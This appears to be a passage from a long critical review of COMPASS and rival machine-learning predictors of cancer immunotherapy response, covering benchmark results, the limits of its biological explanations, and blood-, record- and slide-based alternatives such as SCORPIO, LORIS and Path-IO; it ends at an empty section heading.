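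It is doubtful that the gates can learn real drug effects from these data. All the patients in the two atezolizumab cohorts had bladder or kidney cancer, so the gate for PD-L1 drugs may partly reflect those cancers. Only one of the eight cohorts, with 41 patients, had ipilimumab as its listed drug. When the researchers left that cohort out, the gate for CTLA-4 drugs had few or no patients to learn from.

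The other three changes add tasks during training. BioCOMPASS has to predict 42 pathway scores from its representation of the genes, and older markers such as TIDE from its concepts. The third task trains the concepts as a group to match independent estimates of how many cells of each type the tumour contains. This third task answers only part of the researchers' objection that COMPASS's concept scores go unchecked, because the model can use any mixture of the 44 concepts to match an estimate, so the concept named after plasma cells may not track plasma cells. Hospitals would need only the gene activity and the treatment to use the model, not this extra information.

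BioCOMPASS beat COMPASS on all the main averages. Accuracy rose from 63.1 to 70.0 percent, AUC from 0.710 to 0.736 and F1 from 0.467 to 0.540. The improvement in AUC is small, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. In the four largest cohorts, recall fell from 62 to 55 percent.

To find out which changes mattered, Hashim and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
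|---|---|---|---|
| Full BioCOMPASS | 70.0% | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Without treatment gating | 72.1% | 0.642 | 0.482 |
| Without pathway task | 72.2% | 0.675 | 0.521 |
| Without older-marker task | 72.6% | 0.683 | 0.519 |
| Without concept matching | 72.5% | 0.681 | 0.525 |
| Original COMPASS | 63.1% | 0.710 | 0.467 |

The BioCOMPASS paper concludes that treatment gating contributes most, because AUC fell furthest without it. But removing any one of the four additions raised accuracy, so by that measure each one made the model worse. BioCOMPASS without gating is COMPASS plus three extra training tasks, yet its AUC is almost seven points lower than that of COMPASS. Either those tasks lower AUC substantially and gating more than makes up for it, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. The reduced versions had five runs each and the full model had four, but that difference seems too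 small to explain the gap.

The pathway task is meant to improve the encoder, but the paper describes the encoder as frozen during fine-tuning. If the encoder was frozen, the task could not have changed the predictions, and removing it should have made no difference beyond chance. The researchers may have trained part of the encoder after all.

These doubts apply more to BioCOMPASS than to the COMPASS baseline. Researchers usually tune their own model more than the one they compare it with, and this team ran COMPASS with its default settings. Any resulting bias would lower COMPASS's score, so its AUC of 0.710 is more likely to be too low than too high.

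### Three new cohorts at UNSW

The York patients all came from cohorts that the developers knew. Liang and colleagues looked for patients that no model in their comparison had been trained on. They found three public cohorts with bulk RNA sequencing, kept only samples taken before treatment and processed all the raw data the same way. Patients in the Cho and Poddubskaya cohorts had non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer, and those in the Ribas cohort had melanoma.

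They ran two versions of COMPASS, one fine-tuned in the linear mode and one in the partial mode, without further training. The methods section describes both as fine-tuned on all the developers' cohorts, but the discussion gives the number of cohorts as 15 rather than 16. The discrepancy doesn't affect the test, since neither version was trained on the three new cohorts.

The paper labels its F1 scores as macro F1, but they fit ordinary F1 for responders. One of the other models has an accuracy of 69 percent and an F1 of zero in the Cho cohort. A macro F1 of zero would require the model to be wrong about every patient. If the scores are ordinary F1, they can be combined with the accuracy and the size of each cohort to work out how many patients COMPASS classified correctly:

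| Cohort | Mode | AUC | Accuracy | Responders found | Non-responders ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho | Linear | 0.55 | 44% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 11 |
| Cho | Partial | 0.55 | 50% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 11 |
| Ribas | Linear | 0.36 | 42% | 2 of 22 | 18 of 26 |
| Ribas | Partial | 0.48 | 50% | 1 of 22 | 23 of 26 |
| Poddubskaya | Linear | 0.31 | 28% | 7 of 41 | 10 of 20 |
| Poddubskaya | Partial | 0.45 | 48% | 17 of 41 | 12 of 20 |

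Across the three cohorts, the partial version selected 21 of 68 responders (31 percent) and 17 of 57 non-responders (30 percent), about what random selection would achieve. The linear version did worse, selecting 16 percent of responders and 42 percent of non-responders. A better cut-off would not have fixed either version, because the AUCs, which don't depend on the cut-off, are also close to 0.5 or below it.

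The other bulk models had mixed results:

| Model | Cho AUC | Ribas AUC | Poddubskaya AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKCScore | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| NetBio | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| IRNet | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 (PD-1 drugs only) |
| TNBC-ICI | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| COMPASS, partial | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| COMPASS, linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

IKCScore is a fixed formula for lung cancer, IRNet is a neural network built around known biological pathways, and TNBC-ICI is a gene panel for one type of breast cancer. No model had the highest AUC in all three cohorts. NetBio had the highest accuracy in each, but it had an advantage because the researchers retrained it on every cohort, whereas they tested COMPASS without training it on any local patients.

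Liang and colleagues suggest that COMPASS did poorly because broad pretraining doesn't always help with a narrow clinical task, particularly when new tumours differ from those in The Cancer Genome Atlas. That is possible, but the benchmark can't test it because the models also differ in the genes they use, their training patients and their design. A direct test would compare COMPASS with the same network without pretraining.

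### Problems with the UNSW test

The Cho cohort, with five responders and 11 non-responders, is too small to distinguish a useless model from a good one. COMPASS's AUC there was 0.55, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.87. The other two cohorts are more informative, with intervals for the partial version of 0.31 to 0.65 in the Ribas cohort and 0.29 to 0.61 in the Poddubskaya cohort, both below the average of 0.71 that COMPASS reached in York.

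According to the title of the original study, however, the Ribas patients received a checkpoint inhibitor (a PD-L1 drug) together with drugs that block MAPK signalling, a pathway that makes many melanomas grow. MAPK inhibitors can shrink a melanoma directly, so some of the 22 responders may have responded to them and not to the checkpoint inhibitor. COMPASS has no information about treatment, so it could not have allowed for this. The partial version selected only four of the 48 patients, as one might expect if many of these tumours showed few signs of an immune attack and shrank for another reason. The cohort shows what can go wrong if a hospital uses COMPASS for patients on this combination, but it is a poor test of whether the model predicts response to checkpoint inhibitors.

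NetBio's perfect score on the 48 patients in the same cohort, where no other model exceeded 0.61, suggests that information about the outcomes of the patients it was tested on had reached the model. This could happen if, for example, the selection of genes or pathways used everyone's outcomes before the test began. Liang and colleagues blame overfitting, but a model that had only memorised its training patients should do badly on the one patient left out of each round of training. A leak of this kind would not affect COMPASS, which was not trained on this cohort, but it would make the benchmark a less reliable guide to how COMPASS compares with its rivals.

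At least one other result in the benchmark can't be right. In a head and neck cancer cohort with eight responders and 12 non-responders, DeepGeneX, a model for single-cell data, has an accuracy of 100 percent and an F1 of zero. If it had classified every patient correctly, its F1 would be 1.

The most serious concern is COMPASS's worst result, an AUC of 0.31 for the linear version in the Poddubskaya cohort. The confidence interval (0.16 to 0.46) is entirely below 0.5, the value expected from random ranking, so the model seems to have ranked patients in the wrong order. This could be chance, since it is the lowest of six results. The cohort is also unusual. Liang and colleagues list 41 of its 61 patients (67 percent) as responders, while only about 20 percent of patients with this cancer usually respond to a checkpoint inhibitor.

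Perhaps many of the patients also received chemotherapy, or the original records count stable disease as a response. Alternatively, someone may have swapped the two labels. In that case, the response rate would be 33 percent, and COMPASS's AUC would be 0.69 in the linear mode and 0.55 in the partial mode. IRNet's AUC would rise from 0.32 to 0.68, but IKCScore's would fall from 0.58 to 0.42, so the other models' results don't show whether the labels were swapped. Someone would have to check the labels against the original study's records.

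It is also unclear whether Liang and colleagues prepared the input correctly. They converted the gene counts to TPM, added 1 and took the logarithm, which they describe as consistent with the developers' procedure. The package documentation on PyPI lists TPM as the input and doesn't mention a logarithm. Zitnik Lab distributes the model with a file of preprocessing data, so the software alters the input somehow, but the lab doesn't specify how in its description.

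If the software takes the logarithm itself, the UNSW data went through that step twice. With natural logarithms, a gene at 1,000 TPM would then have a value of 2.1 instead of 6.9, and a gene at 10 TPM would have 1.2 instead of 2.4. Differences between genes would shrink, and the model would receive values unlike any in its training data. If the software doesn't take the logarithm, the UNSW researchers may have prepared the data correctly, and a hospital that followed the documentation could get the wrong predictions. The question remains open, but COMPASS took less than 30 seconds per cohort, so anyone with the three public datasets could quickly run both kinds of input and compare the results.

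The developers seem aware of the general problem. According to Consultant360, they say COMPASS still needs "reproducible inference pipelines", meaning a fixed procedure that gives every laboratory the same prediction from the same raw data.

The UNSW benchmark is weak evidence that COMPASS fails in general, because one cohort is tiny, another received additional drugs and the third has a puzzling response rate. Still, the benchmark tested COMPASS on patients from outside the 16 cohorts, and the model did not clearly beat chance in any of the three groups. The York result can't show whether COMPASS works on outside patients, because its patients came from the developers' own cohorts.

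### Why predictors fail in new cohorts

Amelia and colleagues at Imperial College London looked for the reasons by studying patients with melanoma or kidney cancer who had received PD-1 drugs. From four cohorts with 360 patients, they derived 20 gene panels for predicting response. They then ran 75 experiments, testing each panel only on cohorts other than the one it came from.

The average Matthews correlation was 0.016, barely above the 0 expected from guessing. A test that selected 50 percent of responders and 48 percent of non-responders would score about the same. COMPASS was not part of the study, but pooling the UNSW counts for its partial version over the three cohorts gives a similar correlation of about 0.01.

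Amelia and colleagues looked for the cause in three steps. They first confirmed with a statistical test that gene activity differed markedly between cohorts. They then applied quantile normalisation, which keeps the ranking of genes within each sample but gives every sample the same distribution of values. This raised the average correlation only to 0.026. Finally, they restricted the predictions to patients whose tumours most resembled those in the training cohort, and the correlation reached 0.41 in the best case.

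They conclude that the main cause is brittle models, not technical differences between laboratories. Brittleness is a plausible cause, because many gene panels will fit the outcomes by luck when thousands of genes are available and a cohort has about 90 patients. But the evidence does not rule out technical differences as the main cause, because quantile normalisation corrects only some of them. If one laboratory's method gives readings for interferon genes twice as high as another's, those genes will rank higher in all of its samples, and normalisation will not remove the error.

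The figure of 0.41 also needs caution because it is the best of several noisy subgroup results, and the best of such results is usually partly luck. If it holds up, a laboratory could check how closely a new tumour resembles those in the training data and decline to make a prediction when the match is poor. Fewer patients would get a result, but the results would be more reliable.

Amelia and colleagues recommend transfer learning, which COMPASS already uses through pretraining and fine-tuning. The model's AUC in York suggests this helps, at least in melanoma, but the UNSW results suggest it doesn't solve the problem.

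It matters to a hospital whether a change shifts all the scores or alters which patients respond. Different equipment or a lower response rate may only misplace the cut-off, which the hospital can correct using its own records. An additional drug, an unfamiliar cancer or another definition of response can change the link between gene activity and outcome. If it does, the model no longer ranks patients correctly and needs new training data.

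To find out which problem it has, a hospital would need to measure the AUC in its own past patients, which takes more patients than most published cohorts contain. If 30 percent respond and the true AUC is about 0.7, measuring it to within 0.1 would take roughly 140 patients, and measuring it to within 0.05 would take about 550. The three UNSW cohorts had 125 patients combined.

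## Biological explanations for individual patients

COMPASS explains each prediction it makes. These explanations could help researchers even if the predictions prove less accurate than hoped, because knowing why some tumours resist treatment would suggest targets for new drugs. Zitnik Lab says that COMPASS highlights "the biology driving that response", which is a claim about causes. ecancer's version of the university's release uses more cautious wording: gene activity in some unexpected non-responders "correlated with processes that impeded immune response".

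### What a response map shows

The developers call the explanation a personalised response map. It traces one patient's prediction back to the concepts that raised or lowered it, then to the gene signatures behind each concept and the genes behind each signature. Kasianov reports that the team put an interactive version online.

An invented patient shows how to read such a map. The patient's tumour contains many killer T cells, so it looks inflamed, but it grows during treatment. Concepts not listed here score zero, which is average.

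| Concept | Score | Weight | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotoxic T cells | 2.0 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| TGF-beta signalling | 1.5 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Blood-vessel lining | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| B cells | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Constant | | | −0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.5** |

A total of −1.5 gives a response probability of 0.18. With only the T cells and the constant, it would have been 0.80. The other three concepts, mainly TGF-beta, changed the prediction from likely responder to likely non-responder.

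The user can then look at the signatures that make up the TGF-beta score. Suppose the score is the average of two signatures, 1.0 for genes in the TGF-beta pathway itself and 2.0 for genes that fibroblasts switch on in response to TGF-beta. Most of the signal then comes from fibroblasts, perhaps from their collagen genes. A doctor might plausibly conclude that T cells reached the tumour but got stuck in connective tissue, though the map alone isn't enough to establish this.

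### Four patterns in inflamed tumours

In real inflamed tumours that did not respond, the developers found four patterns, according to Kasianov:

- **TGF-beta signalling.** *TGF-β in T Cell Biology*, a review, explains that TGF-beta suppresses T cells directly. It also stops dendritic cells, which present antigens to T cells, from maturing.
- **Endothelial exclusion.** The endothelium is the layer of cells that lines blood vessels, which T cells have to cross to enter a tumour.
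- **CD4 T-cell dysfunction.** CD4 T cells mostly support other immune cells. If they work badly, killer T cells may not multiply or last.
- **B-cell deficiency.** B cells are best known for producing antibodies, but Liang and colleagues note that they also help to activate T cells and sustain their attack after treatment.

Neither Kasianov nor Consultant360 reports how many patients had each pattern. These counts matter because, with 43 concepts, an apparent explanation can be found for almost any failure. If each concept had an unusually unfavourable score in 5 percent of tumours, and the concepts varied independently, 89 percent of all tumours would have at least one such score, including tumours from patients who responded. The concepts overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a pattern is evidence of resistance only if it is more common in inflamed tumours that failed to respond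 than in those that responded.

T-cell exclusion is also an odd explanation for an inflamed tumour, because T cells have by definition already spread through it. This contradiction probably arises because bulk sequencing can't show where the T cells are. If the developers used gene activity to decide which tumours were inflamed, some of those tumours would not look inflamed under a microscope.

### TGF-beta in the 2018 atezolizumab study

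This distinction was central to the best-known study of TGF-beta and checkpoint inhibitors, *TGF-β attenuates tumour response to PD-L1 blockade* (Mariathasan, Turley and colleagues, 2018). The study analysed gene activity in urothelial tumours from 298 patients in the IMvigor210 trial of atezolizumab, of whom 68 responded and 230 did not. Responders had higher killer T-cell activity and mutational burden, while non-responders had higher TGF-beta signalling. Each of the three measures added information that the other two lacked.

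The researchers also examined where the T cells were, and the useful markers turned out to depend on it:

| Type of tumour | Share | What went with response |
|---|---|---|
| Inflamed (T cells among the cancer cells) | 26% | High T-cell activity, many mutations |
| Excluded (T cells held in surrounding tissue) | 47% | Low TGF-beta activity in fibroblasts, many mutations |
| Desert (few or no T cells) | 27% | None of the three |

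Fibroblasts in inflamed tumours also had raised TGF-beta activity, but in those tumours it had no significant link with response, which fits poorly with the idea that TGF-beta makes inflamed tumours resist treatment. The 2018 data would therefore give little reason to blame TGF-beta if the invented patient's T cells were really among the cancer cells, though it would be a good explanation if they were stuck outside. Only about 60 of the tumours with both gene data and a known type were inflamed, so the study could have missed a weak effect.

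Mariathasan and colleagues tested whether TGF-beta causes resistance, using mice with a breast cancer that keeps T cells at its edge. Antibodies against PD-L1 and TGF-beta each had little or no effect alone, but together they shrank the tumours, and T cells moved towards the centre. When the researchers removed the killer T cells before treatment, the tumours did not shrink. A second mouse model gave similar results, and *TGF-β in T Cell Biology* describes promising results with the same combination in a mouse model of colon cancer.

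### Is the 2018 study independent support?

The patient data come from IMvigor210, one of COMPASS's 16 cohorts, so they are not independent of the model. If the developers fine-tuned COMPASS on all 298 patients, this cohort supplied 29 percent of the non-responders in the training data. A model trained on these patients should find the link with TGF-beta again, even if the link was peculiar to that trial.

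*scPER*, which presents a method for estimating cell types from bulk RNA, suggests that TGF-beta weakens the response by inhibiting CD4 T cells that have not yet encountered their antigen. That would connect two of COMPASS's four patterns, but the analysis uses the same 298 patients. Roche, which helped to develop COMPASS, also owns Genentech, where most of the 2018 authors worked.

The mouse experiments are better support because they do not depend on the patients' outcomes. The later IMvigor130 trial is also better support, because it found in different patients that those with the highest fibroblast TGF-beta scores did worse on atezolizumab than on chemotherapy, although the drug, disease and company were the same. To test whether COMPASS adds independent evidence, its developers could check whether a high TGF-beta score still lowers predictions in other cancers when they use the version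 fine-tuned without IMvigor210.

### Immune deserts that responded

Much less is public about the opposite case, in which patients responded even though their tumours contained few immune cells. According to ecancer, gene activity in these tumours often suggested processes that encourage "other types of immune activity", but the article doesn't name the processes.

One possible explanation comes from outside research on a score called beta-alt, which is high when a tumour has low TGF-beta signalling and poor DNA repair (UCSF, 2025). Tumours with high scores tended to shrink on immunotherapy. Mary Helen Barcellos-Hoff and her colleagues expected these tumours to be full of lymphocytes, the group of immune cells that includes T cells, but most had few. Poor DNA repair may give such a tumour more abnormal proteins for T cells to recognise, and with little TGF-beta, less stops T cells from entering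 once the drug has activated them.

A comparison in the 2018 study is consistent with this. Among three groups of tumours that Mariathasan and colleagues defined by molecular subtype, the group with the least T-cell activity and the fewest mutations responded well, while a group with much higher TGF-beta activity responded poorly. However, the beta-alt research also used data from IMvigor210, so the two findings are not independent.

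Another possibility is that some apparent immune deserts do contain T cells, but the biopsy missed them because it sampled only a small piece of the tumour.

### Measurement, reliance and cause

When a response map shows TGF-beta as the reason a treatment failed, a user may conclude that the score measures TGF-beta signalling, that the model relied on the score, and that the signalling made the treatment fail. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

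Reliance is the easiest to establish because every prediction is calculated from the concept scores, so a user can change one score and recalculate. Setting the invented patient's TGF-beta score to zero raises the probability of response from 0.18 to 0.65, which shows how much the prediction depended on that score.

Even so, a different model could make identical predictions for different reasons. Suppose the scores for TGF-beta and fibroblasts are always equal. A classifier that gives TGF-beta a weight of −1.4 and fibroblasts zero then makes the same predictions as one with the weights swapped. For a tumour that scores 1.5 on both, one map would attribute the whole −2.1 to TGF-beta and the other to fibroblasts, and accuracy can't show which map is right. The developers have released versions of COMPASS fine-tuned on different sets of cohorts, so anyone could check whether these versions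 give the same explanation for the same patient.

The main evidence that the concept scores measure what their names suggest is how the developers built the concepts. Each draws on gene signatures that researchers had already linked to a cell type or process, so the scores very likely have some connection with their names. But as Hashim and colleagues object, training does not check the scores against outside measurements, and neither Consultant360 nor the university's release mentions a later comparison with cell counts or stained tissue.

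The causal claim has the least support. COMPASS learned from observational data, so its TGF-beta score may only correlate with the real cause of non-response. For example, advanced tumours might have more active fibroblasts but respond less often for some other reason, and the developers could not fully adjust for stage. Experiments in mice support the TGF-beta pattern, though they did not test COMPASS's own score. The public accounts of COMPASS describe no experiments on the other three patterns.

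Consultant360 lists "mechanistic hypothesis generation" among the uses that the developers propose, and this is a reasonable use of the current maps. Doctors would need evidence that a hypothesis is true before using it to tell a patient why a drug failed or to choose a second drug.

### What a score can carry besides its name

A concept score is a single number that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions, regardless of the concept it is named after. The score can therefore reflect something else that affects response.

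Cell proliferation is a likely example. COMPASS has no access to a tumour's mutation count, but Mariathasan and colleagues found that genes for cell division and DNA repair were more active in tumours with many mutations. A "cell proliferation" score could therefore partly substitute for the mutation count. In the 2018 data, the activity of MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells, slightly improved a prediction based on mutation count alone. It added nothing once the prediction also included TGF-beta, probably because MKI67 tended to be low where TGF-beta was high. If a map shows proliferation raising a patient's chances, the underlying reason may be many mutations, little TGF-beta or both.

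The B-cell pattern could have a similar flaw. Lymph nodes are full of B cells, so a biopsy of a cancer that has spread to one will contain many B cells, whatever the tumour is like. If patients with lymph-node biopsies also respond more often, the model could learn to treat B-cell genes as a favourable sign. "B-cell deficiency" would then partly mean that the sample came from another organ. The developers could test for this by comparing patients whose biopsies came from the same organ.

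A name can also cover genes with opposite links to response. In the 2018 study, the interferon-gamma signalling gene for interferon gamma itself was more active in responders, while the one for part of its receptor was more active in non-responders. A high score for interferon-gamma signalling could therefore indicate either response or non-response, depending on how a model weights the two genes.

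Linear fine-tuning limits the problem by leaving the concept scores unchanged, but it can't remove it, because even a pretrained score can depend on genes outside its own signatures.

### The UNSW pathway analysis

Liang and colleagues tested whether different models find the same biology. They first selected the genes whose importance to COMPASS's predictions in their three new cohorts was far above average. They then searched four public databases for pathways that contained more of these genes than expected by chance. For example, if 100 of 15,672 genes are important, a pathway of 157 genes should contain about one of them by chance, so six would stand out.

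They compared COMPASS with four other models whose important genes or pathways also depend on the patients they analyse:

| Model | Type of data | Pathways found |
|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | Bulk | 15 |
| IRNet | Bulk | 23 |
| NetBio | Bulk | 38 |
| PRECISE | Single-cell | 239 |
| Tres | Single-cell | 331 |

The three bulk models had no pathway in common, so a researcher looking for a drug target would get a different list from each.

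The models' explanations differ less than they appear to, because they use different terms for biological processes. IRNet can report only pathways from one database, and most of those it found concern metabolism. NetBio also scores whole pathways instead of single genes, so one process can appear under two names. When Liang and colleagues grouped similar pathways into broader themes, COMPASS and NetBio shared one about collagen and cell attachment to it, which would fit with fibroblasts holding T cells back. COMPASS also shared an interferon-gamma response theme with the two single-cell models.

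Several of the pathways that COMPASS shared with the single-cell models concern infections, including human papillomavirus. Liang and colleagues warn that these results may reflect general immune activity rather than an effective attack on the cancer, because the immune system uses some of the same signals against viruses and tumours. This distinction matters most in inflamed tumours that do not respond to treatment.

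The analysis tests the response maps only indirectly, because it used gene importance, not concept scores. COMPASS also predicted no better than chance in these cohorts. The genes behind a wrong prediction may have nothing to do with the biology of response, so the comparison would be more informative in patients whose outcomes the models predict well.

### How to test the explanations

To check whether COMPASS's concepts are named accurately, researchers could divide each biopsy in two. They would run COMPASS on bulk sequencing data from one half and use single-cell sequencing to measure the share of each cell type in the other. Across many patients, the plasma-cell score should rise with the share of plasma cells, and track it more closely than the share of T cells or B cells. The two halves will never match perfectly, so the researchers would also need to know how much two pieces of the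 same tumour normally differ.

This works for cell types, but "CD4 T-cell dysfunction" is a state, and single-cell studies don't yet agree on how to define such states. *sigNATURE maps cohort-specific T-cell states to reproducible programs of ICI response* (Kamath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked up markers of response from a melanoma study and a lung cancer study in an atlas of 308,043 T cells. The melanoma markers were strongly active in two of the atlas's 14 groups of killer T cells, and the main lung marker was active in seven others. Defining states by the atlas improved prediction from an AUC of 0.47 to 0.97 in one cohort, but only from 0.47 to 0.53 in another. The cohorts had only 11 and 13 patients, so neither result is reliable. Anyone checking COMPASS's T-cell concepts would have to choose a definition before looking at the scores.

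Identifying the two patterns that involve exclusion requires tests that show where cells are. In *Temporal and spatial composition of the tumor microenvironment predicts response*, Greenwald, Nederlof and colleagues (2026) found that T-cell infiltration at tumour borders was among the most informative measures in an aggressive form of breast cancer.

For TGF-beta, much of the necessary data already exists. Mariathasan and colleagues had both gene activity and the location of T cells for 244 patients, and published the processed data. The COMPASS team could run the version of the model fine-tuned without these patients and check whether its TGF-beta score is linked to non-response only in excluded tumours, as in the original study. If the link also appeared in tumours with T cells among the cancer cells, that would be a new finding and a reason to take the response maps more seriously.

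Only an intervention can show that a pattern causes resistance. The 2018 mouse experiment is a good example, because it compared each antibody alone with the combination, then removed the killer T cells to see whether they were responsible for the effect. Researchers could similarly restore B cells in mice that lack them, or treat the blood vessels so that T cells can cross. To test COMPASS itself, they would first use it to score the tumours and predict which would benefit. In a trial, they could randomly assign patients to receive a checkpoint inhibitor with or without a TGF-beta blocker, then check whether adding the blocker helps patients with high TGF-beta scores more than those with low scores.

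## Predictors that use blood tests, tissue slides and clinical records

COMPASS needs RNA sequencing of a tumour sample, which most patients don't get in routine care. Several rival models use data that hospitals already collect, such as blood counts, medical records and the tissue slides pathologists use to diagnose cancer. Hospitals have little reason to pay for sequencing if these models predict as well as COMPASS. But if RNA adds information that the cheaper data lack, the best predictor may combine both.

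### SCORPIO and routine blood tests

Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Mount Sinai in New York built SCORPIO to use two standard blood panels and a few clinical facts such as age, sex and body mass index. One panel counts blood cells, and the other measures substances such as albumin, the main protein in blood plasma. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *New AI Tool Uses Routine Blood Tests To Predict Immunotherapy Response for*, senior researcher Luc Morris describes the method as ensemble machine learning, which combines several algorithms. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Based Model Could Predict Cancer Immunotherapy Outcomes*, SCORPIO was trained to calculate the probability of survival, whereas COMPASS was trained on tumour shrinkage.

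The study is far larger than anything COMPASS has had. Yoo, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy for cancer using routine blood tests*, used 9,745 patients on checkpoint inhibitors:

| Patients | Number | Types of cancer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | 1,628 | 17 | Training |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, two further groups | 2,511 | 19 | Internal test |
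| Ten phase 3 trials | 4,447 | 6 | Outside test |
| Mount Sinai | 1,159 | 18 | Outside test |

The researchers measured how well SCORPIO predicted survival by calculating its AUC at five times between six and 30 months. The AUC is roughly the chance that a patient who had died by that time had a worse score than one who was still alive. SCORPIO's median AUC was 0.76 in both internal test groups, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 for mutational burden. It was less accurate at predicting "clinical benefit", meaning a response or prolonged stable disease, with an AUC of 0.71 in one group and 0.64 in the other, compared with 0.55 and 0.57 for mutational burden.

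SCORPIO also outperformed the PD-L1 stain in the outside groups. Reynolds reports in *Can AI Help Predict Which Cancer Patients Should Be Treated with Immunotherapy?* that SCORPIO did better among ordinary hospital patients than among trial participants. Diego Chowell, the lead investigator, credits the varied patients in the training data. A simpler explanation is that blood tests are good at identifying people in poor health, and trials have fewer such people because they usually exclude frail patients.

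The main doubt about SCORPIO is that much of its success may be prognostic, because low albumin often goes with malnutrition or inflammation and would shorten life on almost any treatment. The phase 3 trials could help to settle this, as such trials usually have a comparison group.

However, blood markers can also predict response to a particular treatment, not just general prognosis. The review *Peripheral blood biomarkers for predicting response to PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors* describes an older lung cancer score, LIPI, that gives one point for a high ratio of neutrophils to other white cells and one for a raised level of LDH, an enzyme that damaged cells release. Among patients on checkpoint inhibitors, those with no points lived longest, but this pattern did not appear among patients on chemotherapy.

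A second blood sample after treatment begins can add information about the drug's early effect. A lung cancer model called DIREct-On combines T-cell counts and tumour DNA levels in the blood before treatment with the change in those DNA levels soon after treatment starts. It predicted lasting benefit better than any of these measures alone, according to *Peripheral blood biomarkers in PD-1/PD-L1 immunotherapy*. Doctors can't use such a model to decide whether to start the drug, but it might reveal before the first scan that the drug isn't working.

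### LORIS, a formula with six features

LORIS is simple enough to calculate by hand. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *LORIS robustly predicts patient outcomes with immune checkpoint blockade therapy using common*, analysed 2,881 patients with 18 types of cancer. They trained their main model on 964 of them, using the same definition of response as COMPASS's developers. The model is a logistic regression:

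LORIS = 1 / (1 + e^(−*S*))

*S* = 0.0371*T* − 0.8775*P* + 0.5382*A* − 0.0330*N* + 0.0049*Y* + *C* − 2.0886

The six features are:

- *T*, the tumour's mutations per million letters of DNA, up to a maximum of 50
- *P*, which is 1 if the patient has already had chemotherapy or a targeted drug and 0 otherwise
- *A*, blood albumin in grams per decilitre
- *N*, the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes in the blood, up to 25
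- *Y*, age in years, up to 85
- *C*, an adjustment for the type of cancer, from −1.12 for pancreatic to +0.55 for oesophageal cancer, and close to zero for melanoma and non-small-cell lung cancer

A 65-year-old with non-small-cell lung cancer, 10 mutations per million letters, albumin of 4.0, a neutrophil ratio of 4 and no earlier treatment has an *S* of 0.62 and a score of 0.65. If the patient had already had chemotherapy, the score would be 0.44, below the developers' cut-off of 0.5. About 24 more mutations per million letters would bring it back to 0.65.

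A score of 0.65 means a less than 65 percent chance of response, because the developers weighted the training data as if responders and non-responders were equally common, which pushes the scores up. In their test patients, the response rate exceeded 50 percent only for scores above about 0.70 and was below 10 percent for scores under about 0.27. About a tenth of patients were in each of these ranges, so LORIS gives a less decisive answer for most people.

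The large weight on earlier treatment is hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy may weaken the immune system, but say the feature may also reflect how doctors choose treatments. The feature will become less useful as more patients receive checkpoint inhibitors first. A version of the model without it performed only slightly worse, and the difference was not significant.

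The researchers compared 20 machine-learning models, including neural networks, and none beat LORIS, the six-feature formula. A random forest with the same six features had an AUC of 0.86 on its training patients but 0.74 on 515 patients the hospital treated later. LORIS hardly overfitted, with an AUC of 0.74 in training and 0.75 on the later patients.

Its AUC was 0.70 in another 453 patients from the same hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Its highest AUC, 0.79, was in 35 patients from elsewhere, only five of whom responded. The researchers had no albumin or neutrophil ratio values for these 35 patients and used the training averages instead, so the result provides almost no evidence about the blood measurements.

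Chang and colleagues also tested LORIS on 841 patients who had never received a checkpoint inhibitor, a test that COMPASS lacks. The AUC for survival at times from six months to three years was 0.60 or 0.61 in these patients, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 in patients on the drugs. Relative to patients in the highest tenth of scores, those in the lowest tenth had a hazard ratio for death of 1.3 without the drugs and 7.8 with them.

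LORIS therefore seems to be more than a measure of general health. But treatment was not randomized, and the selection rules matched patients by cancer type but not by stage. A score may distinguish among people with advanced disease better than among people with earlier disease, whatever drugs they take.

### Path-IO and the arrangement of cells

Path-IO, a model from MD Anderson, estimates a lung cancer patient's risk from digital images of the slides pathologists use for diagnosis. It does this by identifying niches, which are recognisable arrangements of tumour cells and surrounding tissue. Slides show where the immune cells are, an advantage over the bulk RNA data that COMPASS uses, which lacks this information.

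The researchers studied 797 MD Anderson patients on checkpoint inhibitors for metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer. They then tested the model on 280 patients from the Mayo Clinic, the French cancer centre Gustave Roussy and a phase 3 trial. MD Anderson's *AACR* (2026) reports more than 1,000 validation patients, which must include the hospital's own patients.

The ASCO Post's *Metastatic NSCLC* reports the results as a concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk was the first to die or to have their cancer grow. The C-index uses the same scale as AUC.

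| | Survival, discovery | Survival, test | Time to growth or death, discovery | Time to growth or death, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Path-IO | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Path-IO did better than PD-L1 throughout, but its C-index of 0.58 in the test cohort is modest. Adding scans and clinical data raised the C-index from 0.63 to 0.75 for survival and from 0.58 to 0.70 for time to tumor growth or death, about as large a gain as the slides gave over PD-L1. Neither MD Anderson nor The ASCO Post gives the score for clinical data alone, so the slides may add much less to a doctor's existing records than they add to PD-L1.

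The hospital presents Path-IO as a predictor of response, but these figures measure survival and time until the cancer grew. All the patients received checkpoint inhibitors, so it is unclear, as with COMPASS, whether the model predicts who benefits from these drugs or who would do better regardless of treatment.

### The I3LUNG study

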